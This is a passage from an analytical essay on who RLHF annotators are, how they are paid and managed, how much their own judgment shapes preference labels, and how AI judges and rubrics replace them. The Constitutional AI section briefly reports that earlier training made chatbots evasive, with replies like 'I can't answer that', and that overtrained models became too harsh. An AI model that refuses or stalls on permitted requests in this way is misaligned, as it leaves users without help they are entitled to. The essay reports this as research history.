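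Another of Dzieza's interviewees chatted with a chatbot and rated its responses by whatever criteria she wanted. She often asked about things that had come up with her seven-year-old daughter, such as which dinosaur was the largest. She said she hadn't fully worked out what the company was trying to do with the chatbot. Like the team in Buenos Aires, she didn't know what the client wanted, but she used her own criteria instead of trying to guess, perhaps because the company had told her she could.

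### The nationalities of OpenAI's annotators

OpenAI's papers include two small surveys of people who did compare outputs. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) surveyed annotators on the Reddit summarization project and received 21 responses. About 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino. The others were South African, Serbian, British, Turkish or Indian. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) surveyed InstructGPT's annotators and received 19 responses. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries.

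*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that half of OpenAI's crowd workers are Filipino or Bangladeshi. That figure probably comes from the InstructGPT survey, which fewer than half of the project's 40 or so contractors answered. With so few respondents, a 22% share represents only about four people. OpenAI has also hired many other people since.

Anthropic's 2022 annotators were a very different group. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), they were based solely in the US, 68% were White, and more than 70% held a degree. Both companies' labels are "human preferences" in the technical sense, but neither group was a representative sample of the people who use chatbots.

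An annotator's nationality can affect how well they understand a text, but it doesn't show whether they followed their own judgment or the employer's. Surge AI relabeled a Google dataset in which workers in India had classified Reddit posts by emotion. Surge's employees, who knew American internet culture, judged 30% of the original labels to be wrong, according to Dzieza. For example, a worker had labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. Surge sells labeling, so it had an interest in finding mistakes, but the example is convincing. The worker may not have known the expression, and Google had removed the context. InstructGPT's annotators faced a similar difficulty whenever they had to infer what a customer from another country wanted.

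The two surveys are good evidence that Filipinos compared outputs for OpenAI, but their results don't include the annotators' contracts or pay. A Kenyan trainer told Dzieza that annotation work had moved from Kenya to Nepal, India and the Philippines because companies go wherever costs suit them. GIZ (2026), Germany's international development agency, examined data work in South and Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It recommends fair employment protections, health standards for high-risk work and ways for workers to have a collective voice. These sources give reasons for concern about working conditions in the Philippines, but they don't establish what a Filipino annotator earned for comparing summaries, and that can't be inferred from Kenyan wages.

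### Work in Kenya

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyan workers employed by Sama, an OpenAI contractor, had earned less than $2 an hour helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. Their take-home pay was as low as $1.32 an hour, according to a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They reviewed tens of thousands of passages of toxic text, including detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse.

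This is the best-known case of Kenyan work on a chatbot, but the workers were labeling harmful text so that OpenAI could train a system to detect it, not ranking ChatGPT's answers. Labeling a passage as a description of murder doesn't express a preference. The case is strong evidence about how an AI company's contractor treated its workers, but not about whether preference comparisons record the annotators' views.

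Dzieza's interviews in Nairobi cover a wider range of work. Many of the people he met found tasks through Remotasks, a website run by Scale AI. It mostly paid by the task, and workers often had to complete unpaid training first. Kenyans earned about $5 to $10 an hour early on, but $1 to $3 by the beginning of 2023. Remotasks annotators in the US generally earned $10 to $25. Work could disappear without warning, so one annotator, Victor, woke about every three hours at night to check for new tasks. A wrong answer to a tricky question could get someone banned from a project.

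Annotators weren't allowed to discuss their work and usually knew little about it. Projects had code names such as Whale Segment and Pillbox Bratwurst, and most of the annotators Dzieza spoke to didn't know that Remotasks belonged to Scale. Victor had worked on a task with instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he was probably training ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour. Dzieza doesn't say whether that task involved ranking answers.

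This secrecy matters for the roles that Coyne distinguishes. Annotators who don't know who the developer is can't rely on knowledge of its values, so they can extend its judgment only by following the guidelines and learning from corrections. It is also hard to see how they have any authority over a chatbot's behavior when they don't know which chatbot they are training. But they can still provide evidence. Victor could have accurately reported which of two answers he found clearer without knowing who the developer was.

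Another Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he had stopped following the rules after Remotasks suspended his account for reasons he never learned. He now ran several accounts in different countries and used ChatGPT to do the work. When they spoke, he was having it rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria. He said he got high marks for quality. If his account is accurate, some of the ratings the buyer received weren't human judgments, and the vendor's checks didn't catch this.

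*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025. The most common monthly salary was $200 to $300, compared with a national average of $540, and only one person earned more than $500. Nearly half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone in the middle of both ranges, earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week, would make about $1.15 an hour.

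Only 33 of the 134 respondents reported "verification of user preferences", the questionnaire's closest category to preference comparisons. Most did several kinds of work; 120 labeled data and 67 moderated content. The published results relate pay to hours and experience but not to the type of task, so the salaries don't show what people earn for comparing chatbot answers. The researchers recruited participants through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. People with complaints may be more likely to join such a channel, so the survey may overstate how bad conditions are for Kenyan data workers in general.

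Workers have begun to organize. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health services and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography and then work a second job posing as a sex chatbot. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes James Oyange's efforts to organize a union of digital workers. Oyange took what he thought was a customer service job, but the work was moderating violent and hateful content for social media companies.

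Neither man's story is about ranking answers, but looser non-disclosure agreements could help people who want to know what a set of comparisons represents. Annotators could then describe the guidelines they worked from, how reviewers responded to disagreement and whether anyone had explained a rejection.

### Raters in the United States

Workers in the United States describe some of the same problems in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two organizations surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting.

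The respondents' jobs included rating chatbot responses, moderating content and checking facts. Kirn Gill II compared two versions of Google's search results and ranked them by page quality and how well they met the user's needs. This resembles a preference comparison, but Gill was judging what a user needs and may personally have preferred something else.

About 69% of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of them felt that these times were often too short to do the work accurately. One worker at the vendor Telus, who had to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules, reported getting five minutes' pay per video even if the check took ten. At $14 an hour, the rate two Telus workers gave, taking ten minutes would reduce the effective wage to $7 an hour, slightly less than the federal minimum.

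Similar pressure could affect comparisons. A former worker on Outlier, a platform for training AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length response, grade it and write feedback. An annotator with so little time may judge by features that are quick to check, such as length or formatting. The resulting label might reflect neither the annotator's considered view nor the developer's standard, much like the 2019 labels that rewarded copied sentences.

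Annotators also struggled to find out how employers were judging them. Only 14% thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. The former Outlier worker had expertise in business, but a reviewer without it had marked down one of their responses. The worker said the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". When workers appealed, managers sometimes advised them to raise their average by doing more good work instead.

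Sometimes the employer asked people to judge things they didn't understand. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers if they lacked the expertise to assess them. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it started encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. A rater who can follow the prose of a chemistry answer but not the chemistry may then reward good writing. The rating could be a sincere judgment of the writing, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a preference for the whole answer.

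The survey isn't representative because the organizers circulated it on social media and through worker networks. Its figures are also not always consistent. For example, one passage describes the 31% who had experienced a suspension as "nearly a quarter". The interviews are still useful because they describe specific ways an employer can affect a rating.

Few of these sources are mainly about preference comparisons:

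| Source | Workers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Miceli and colleagues | Annotators in Argentina and Bulgaria | Labeling images and video |
| Miceli and Posada | Data workers in Argentina and Venezuela | Mostly sorting images and text; some comparisons of search results or suggestions |
| Stanford Social Innovation Review | Sama's workers in Kenya | Labeling harmful text |
| Dzieza | Annotators in Kenya, the US and elsewhere | Mixed, including comparisons of chatbot answers by US workers |
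| Wilson and colleagues | 134 data workers in Kenya | Mixed; 33 people verified user preferences |
| Koebler | An organizer in Kenya | Labeling pornography and posing as a chatbot |
| Cockerell | Content moderators in Kenya | Moderating social media |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers in the US | Mixed, including rating search results and chatbot responses |

### Workers who value the job, and what low pay shows

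Many annotators like the work. Anna enjoyed discussing science fiction and mathematical paradoxes with Sparrow, and preferred the job to earning $10 an hour at the local Dollar General store. Another of Dzieza's interviewees, Lewis, often earned around $30 an hour for tasks such as testing whether chatbots would give dangerous advice, and called the work "satisfying and stimulating". Most of the 19 people who answered the InstructGPT survey said they enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair, although satisfied annotators may have been more willing to respond.

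Respondents to the US survey valued flexible hours and working from home, especially those who were ill, disabled or caring for someone. Some took pride in improving AI outputs. One rater had become skilled at judging a language model's accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it until her employer changed her tasks without warning. She complained that the company had stopped using the judgment she had developed.

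Vendors also defend their treatment of workers. Scale told Dzieza that it considers the skills required and the regional cost of living "to ensure fair and competitive compensation". Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, said that its workers earned fair and ethical wages but declined to give details. Geoffrey Irving, a research scientist at DeepMind, said that Sparrow's annotators received at least the living wage for their location. Outsiders can't easily check these general assurances because the companies keep so much about the work confidential.

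*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset of preference comparisons collected through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. According to the paper, Translated's annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, have clearly written contracts and can appeal against bad reviews or disciplinary action. The appeals process is particularly relevant to whose judgment the labels record, because annotators who disagree with a reviewer can appeal instead of giving in. How much this helps depends on whether appeals ever succeed.

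Low pay alone doesn't show that a label isn't a preference. Someone paid a dollar to say which of two songs they like can still answer honestly, even if the pay is unjust. A well-paid tax inspector may spend all day applying rules they disagree with. Some expert annotators earn far more than the people described here, but their employers give them instructions too, and a developer could pay generously for labels that only reproduce its own opinions.

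Pay matters more when annotators depend on it and believe they will lose their job for giving certain answers. In Miceli and Posada's study, Venezuelan platform workers earned about $20 a week on average and reported that the country's minimum wage was about $1 a month. A ban could therefore cost them far more than they could earn in a minimum-wage job. European data workers are often less dependent on this income. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research in which only about 8% relied on data work as their main source of income. Someone who does the work mainly out of interest can more easily risk disagreeing with a reviewer, even if the pay is poor.

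Olivia, one of the Venezuelan workers, has diabetes and had to pay for her own insulin. Data work was her only income, and she told the researchers she couldn't risk losing it. She would have had a strong reason to follow instructions she disagreed with.

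## Testing how much of the annotators remains in the labels

Olivia's situation gave her a reason to hide her own opinion, but it doesn't show how often annotators in her position do so. The labels can provide more direct evidence. If annotators only carried out instructions, their choices would follow the guidelines wherever these give a clear answer, and people with different backgrounds would give the same labels under the same guidelines. Several research groups, mostly outside the companies that train chatbots, have tested predictions like these since 2024.

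### When principles conflict or run out

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) set out to measure discretion. They start with a list of principles, such as "be helpful" and "refer to experts", and ask separately for each one which of two responses follows it better. The answers can combine in three ways:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other. In an emergency, "911" is a more helpful reply than "You should call the emergency telephone number", and no principle counts against it.
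- **Conflict:** the principles favor different responses. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

Annotators need discretion when principles conflict or when none favors either option. In a conflict, the choice shows which principle the annotator put first, but if no principle favors either option, the principles can't explain the choice. When the principles agree, they leave no room for discretion, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against that consensus "arbitrary".

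They applied this method to the harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. They borrowed 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which gathered principles for chatbots from the public, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus, Anthropic's annotators went against it 28.9% of the time, and the PKU annotators did so 14.4% of the time in their overall choices.

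These figures are weaker evidence of annotators' independence than they appear, because Anthropic's annotators had never seen the 21 principles and so were not disobeying them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went against its consensus on the Anthropic data 15.6% and 9.3% of the time, even though they could decline to choose when neither response was clearly better.

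Some of the annotators' choices were probably slips. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people who repeated comparisons after three days picked the same side 68% of the time. People would be that consistent if they made their usual choice 80% of the time and the opposite one 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Equally unsteady annotators would go against the consensus 20% of the time even if they agreed with every principle. This is only a rough guide, since pairs with a consensus should be easier to judge than average.

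*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) objects to the word "arbitrary" and suggests that such annotators have misread or ignored the principles, which doesn't fit people who were never given them. But the paper also points out that the principles a developer writes down can differ from the ones annotators enforce, and cases of conflict are a good place to look for this difference.

For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the annotators' choices agreed with each one when the two conflicted. They then gave each principle a weight, using the same rule that links a reward model's scores to choices.

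In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had some of the lowest. No principle won all its conflicts. The annotators therefore applied an order of priorities that nobody had written down for them. However, Anthropic had asked them about harm, which probably explains why helpfulness ranked so low. The method treats all the annotators as one person. If a principle wins 60% of its conflicts, every annotator may be undecided, or two groups may hold firm and opposite views.

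Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a rule either applies to a case or doesn't, whereas principles have weight and a judge must balance them. A judge who balances principles is still applying the law. Similarly, an annotator can follow the guidelines faithfully and still make a real decision, so the roles of "instruction-follower" and "independent judge" are not entirely separate.

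But judges usually have to give reasons, higher courts can overturn them, and precedents develop slowly. Annotators submit only a choice, and training can quickly spread its effects to millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues liken current practice to a "kangaroo court" in which annotators have unchecked power. That description fits Anthropic's 2022 project better than OpenAI's summarization project, whose annotators had plenty of oversight, although this oversight came from their employer and judges are supposed to be independent of the parties.

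### Did African annotators teach chatbots to write "delve"?

ChatGPT became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". One popular explanation is that these words are more common in the English of the African workers who rated its answers, particularly Nigerian English. If so, the annotators' own English would have visibly affected the model's word choice, since a developer is unlikely to have told them to reward "delve".

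The linguistic evidence so far doesn't support the idea that ChatGPT overuses certain words because they are common in its annotators' varieties of English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020. They searched collections of text from different varieties of English and found no variety in which these words were especially common. However, most of the collections contain only about a million words, so a rare word might appear only a few times in each.

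*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), by the same researchers, tested whether annotators like such words. To find the words, the researchers had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one trained on human feedback and one not, continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 51.4 times per million words in the text from the version trained on human feedback and 0.6 times in the text from the other. The researchers then generated many versions of other abstracts. For 30 of these abstracts, they paired a version that had many of the words overused after training with one of similar length that had few.

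The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them from African countries and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire annotators in those regions. After excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or completed too few items, they had 4,039 ratings from 213 people. The participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time, or two to three more times per hundred choices than an even split.

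The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they report it as highly significant. Their main test treats the ratings as independent, although each participant supplied about 19 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but its reported significance comes from comparing the result with 0% instead of the 50% expected by chance. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, a difference that could easily be luck.

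If the preference is real, it could still matter. In a reward model, a 52.4% chance of being chosen corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. With the penalty described earlier, reinforcement learning that reached its optimum would change the relative probability of two answers as follows:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If β is 0.05, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about seven. A taste barely detectable in the annotators could therefore become obvious in the chatbot.

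Even so, the experiment doesn't support the claim about African annotators and "delve". The researchers removed every text containing "delve" or other notorious words, because people have become suspicious of them. They also had no comparison group from outside Africa, so they can't show that Africans like these words more than other people do. Participants even tended to reject texts with "nuanced", choosing them 46.6% of the time, although the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

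Juzek and Ward leave open whether the participants' age, location, dialect or task explains the result. Someone skimming an unfamiliar abstract might take certain words as a sign of quality, much as the 2019 annotators may have used copying as a sign of accuracy. This would add something to the data that the employer didn't ask for, but it would come from the job rather than from African English. To test the popular claim, researchers would have to show the same texts, some with "delve", to people in Nigeria, Kenya, Britain and the United States.

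### The same instructions, different backgrounds

Other studies do compare groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Everyone got the same definitions of five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, and rated responses from the same pool. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants gave ratings for emotional awareness 44% higher than White participants' ratings. (These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than its size.)

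The instructions were the same for everyone, so they can't explain these differences. But background often made no detectable difference. The researchers tested the effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity on ratings of each of the five qualities, and found significant effects in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings. People from the same group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on the same scale as kappa, was only between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group. Knowing that an annotator is a conservative or a woman is therefore fairly little help in predicting how they will rate a particular response.

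Geography seems to matter in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), an analysis of how people labeled tweets for sexism. The odds that Black annotators would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for White annotators, while being in Africa multiplied the odds by 0.06. If the two effects simply combine, a Black annotator in Africa would have about a third of the odds of a White annotator in the comparison region (5.5 × 0.06 = 0.33). Gender and age made no significant difference, and the tweet itself mattered more than who labeled it.

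Some apparent group effects may come from a few unusual individuals. If a dataset has only a handful of older annotators and two of them are very strict, a simple analysis may make older people in general look strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for each annotator's individual tendency when analyzing datasets of hateful and offensive language. In two of these datasets, no background trait had a clear effect by itself, but traits did matter in combination with the text. In one of the two, explicitly hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, so an effect in one may not hold in another.

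In some tasks, raters' backgrounds also seem to matter little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose the better of two actions in everyday situations. Their tendency to choose actions that showed a given trait was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. This average could hide disagreements about particular situations, but it is evidence that a different workforce does not always produce different labels.

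Overall, these studies suggest that annotators contribute something of their own. They provide less evidence about work in which an employer has screened annotators and corrects their choices. Most of the studies' instructions were short or asked for a personal judgment, which leaves annotators more room to differ than detailed guidelines do.

### Labels that express nobody's settled view

Even when a label doesn't come from the guidelines, the annotator may not have a firm opinion behind it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

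Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this also happens in RLHF. They rank annotators' responses by how much they reveal about what a person values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, reveal a little. Genuine preferences reveal the most, and they tend to stay the same over time and when the wording changes, and to fit with the person's related views. Ghafouri and colleagues treat misunderstandings of the task separately, such as when one annotator gave 91 out of 100 to a reply that only repeated the user's statement.

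They propose several consistency checks to classify a response: repeating the item, rewording it, reordering the options, and comparing the person's answers to related items. They could run only some of these checks on existing data. In PRISM, the dataset in which one person scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100, they found 683 cases of someone rating two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

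The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request is. It has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared similar requests. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, the same annotator's scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

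Some of these differences may not be mistakes, because the researchers decided which requests were equivalent. In one pair, the first person asks how a security researcher would take an app apart without exploiting it, and the second claims to be studying how to test systems for weaknesses. An annotator could reasonably trust one more than the other.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the two halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

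Filtering also reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these were probably close votes that would have changed if the researchers had removed the same number of people at random. It also isn't clear that the remaining annotators had better judgment, since someone who rates nearly everything at 95 will look very consistent and will also push the average up. Still, the result shows that the harm verdicts depended heavily on whose ratings were counted, and that inconsistency doesn't always average out. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

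Another study found similar instability in comparisons of chatbot responses. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They rated the responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between them in pairs, with instructions that were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant. A person's answers in the two formats implied the same choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed on the paired choices (59%). Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, though, and reversals made up only about 12% of cases.

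These results don't transfer directly to contract work, because the people in PRISM and PluriHarms were giving their own views, without an employer's detailed guidelines or a reviewer to correct them. Guidelines can make people label more consistently. Two people applying Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines gave different labels only about 6% of the time, which would hardly be possible if each of them often changed their own mind. But contract workers may also have less time and more reason to guess. An annotator with five minutes for an essay-length response could produce more non-attitudes than a volunteer, despite having much better instructions.

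Working conditions might also push many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change which responses people favor. If exhausted annotators all started to prefer more soothing replies, for example, collecting more labels from them wouldn't cancel the effect. The labels would reflect neither the guidelines nor what the annotators would choose when rested. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who label harmful content rather than rank responses.

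### Separating guidelines, annotators and noise

Researchers could estimate how much each influence contributes by comparing how often two labels for the same item differ. Suppose, in an invented example, that annotators choose between the same pairs of answers:

| Which two labels | How often they differ | What can make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same instructions, different days | 20% | Noise |
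| Different people, same instructions | 30% | Noise and lasting differences between people |
| Different people, different instructions | 45% | Noise, people and instructions |

Noise accounts for 20 of the 45 percentage points, the annotators for 10 and the instructions for 15. Subtracting the rates works because, in a choice between two options, different instructions add a separate amount to the disagreement. If a share *a* of people choose the first answer under one set of instructions and a share *b* do under another, the extra disagreement between the two groups is (a − b)², which is zero when the instructions make no difference.

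None of the studies measured all three rates:

| Study | Guidelines | Annotators | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Large effect: disagreement fell from 26% to 6% | At most a small effect under detailed guidelines | Not measured separately, but also small under detailed guidelines |
| Buyl and colleagues | Not tested, as annotators hadn't seen the principles | Priorities that nobody had written down | Mixed with the annotators' views and GPT-4o's errors |
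| Juzek and Ward | Same for everyone | At most a slight shared taste for certain words | Large enough that the taste may be chance |
| Ali and colleagues | Same for everyone | Some differences between groups, more within them | Not measured |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Not varied | Some people consistently rated requests as more harmful | Substantial |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Same vague instructions, but the format mattered | Not separated from noise | Mixed with the effect of the format |

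Even with the right data, the results depend on what counts as an error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analyzed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, explained their answers, and reviewed them two months later. Errors depended mostly on the sentences when the researchers counted departures from the consensus, but almost entirely on the person when they counted only answers that people later rejected themselves. A developer that counts only departures from the consensus could easily mistake a stable difference of interpretation for carelessness.

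A better experiment would randomly assign annotators to the three kinds of instructions that Röttger and colleagues used: give your own view, apply a short definition, or apply detailed guidelines. Everyone would compare the same pairs of answers and repeat some of the comparisons a few days later. Each group would include both people who had passed the developer's screening test and people who had failed it. Half of the annotators would also be told that a reviewer's approval affected their pay. Any resulting shift towards what the reviewer was likely to want would come from the terms of employment, because the written instructions would be the same.

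Having every annotator label every item would make the results easier to interpret. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) used this design to study how well language models add emojis to text. Differences between annotators accounted for 29% of the variation, and their differing reactions to particular items accounted for another 23%. But only three people took part, and removing one could change which model came first. An experiment on preference comparisons would need many more annotators.

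Researchers can ask commercial annotators for their own opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which contains choices by 3,603 people in five countries. They were hired through a labeling platform for $28 to $90 an hour and instructed, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Comparing their choices with those of similar people working under a developer's usual guidelines and checks would show how much the guidelines and checks change annotators' choices.

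Developers could run part of this experiment cheaply by giving their existing annotators a few hundred comparisons twice. Outsiders usually can't work out the answer from published work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of language technology research from 2018 to 2025, found that papers often leave out annotators' backgrounds, training and pay, and how much they agreed. The shares would vary from one project to another. Where one answer is plainly better, all three could be close to zero, because almost anyone would choose it under almost any instructions.

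## Giving the instructions to an AI judge instead

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge is the most drastic way to change who does the labelling while keeping the instructions the same. If a language model makes the same choices from the same written principles, one might conclude that the preference came from the principles and that the annotators were only a slow and expensive way of applying them.

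This argument assumes that the model bases its choices on the principles. A streaming service can predict which of two films a customer will pick, but the preference is still the customer's. A model that has learned from enough human writing might similarly predict what annotators would choose, with little help from the principles. The argument is therefore stronger when changing the principles changes the model's choices.

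### Anthropic's 16 principles

Anthropic introduced this approach, now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in 2022. The company kept its annotators' labels for helpfulness but replaced all their labels for harmlessness with a "constitution" of 16 short principles (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022).

The researchers started with a model already trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to be harmless. When they asked it for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. They then told it to criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. The new answer called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model did this four times for each of about 183,000 requests, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

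In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each request. An AI judge received the conversation, both answers and one of the principles. One principle asked for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability the judge assigned to each answer, so a label could be 70% for one and 30% for the other. They combined these comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on all of them, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

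Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found this one less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also much less evasive. The annotators on Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded replies like "I can't answer that", while the company wanted a chatbot that explained its objections. The AI judge therefore didn't reproduce the annotators' choices, but gave the company labels closer to what it wanted. (The evaluators had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the new model also benefited from a new standard.)

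The researchers could also change the standard without hiring anyone. Overtrained versions of the model were too harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any harmful request. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help, although they judged it only by reading samples.

This is good evidence that the principles mattered, but they can't have been the only influence. None of them defined "wise" or "polite", so the judge had to rely on what it had learned from human writing about how people use these words. In some runs, the judge was a model trained on annotators' helpfulness comparisons, so earlier human labels may also have affected how it interpreted the principles.

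### Equal averages and different judgments

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of label directly. They took pairs that annotators had already judged, from OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and had Google's PaLM 2 judge them too. Because models tend to favor an answer for its position, the judge saw each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. They then trained one version of a smaller model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. People evaluated both versions, along with the model they had started from:

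| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the version trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

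These averages don't show that the annotators and the AI judge made the same judgments. With the best prompts, the judge matched the annotators on 78% of the summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs. Two models can also get similar scores by winning on different requests. If one beats the starting model on 73 of 100 requests and the other on 71, there may be only 44 requests on which both won.

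But the mismatches don't show that the annotators had a standard of their own either, because people labeling the Reddit summaries disagreed with one another about as often as the judge disagreed with them. However, the judge's 78% covers only pairs the annotators had been confident about.

Another result fits the argument from replacement less well. When the prompt did little more than ask which summary was better, the judge agreed with the annotators 76.1% of the time. Adding detailed instructions like those given to human annotators raised this to only 77.4%, and made almost no difference on helpfulness. Using the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the judge reduced agreement on summaries from 78% to 63%. Most of the agreement must have come from what the judge had learned before it received the instructions. Perhaps people and large models judge summaries similarly, in which case neither the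 annotators nor the guidelines explain much of the agreement.

### Working through a rubric

Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model. This worked at least as well, but a single number shows little about what the judge is rewarding. Many developers and researchers now use a rubric instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics went from testing models to providing rewards for training them.

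Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe one version, developed at Scale AI. Each request has its own list of criteria, and a model checks whether an answer meets each one:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the man should get about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

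Suppose that answer A recommends 150 units and explains the risk, but includes no calculation. Answer B calculates the 780 units correctly, discusses the test results and the need for caution, and then recommends giving the full amount. Under the weights used in training, they would score as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
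| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 units before noting the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Debatable |
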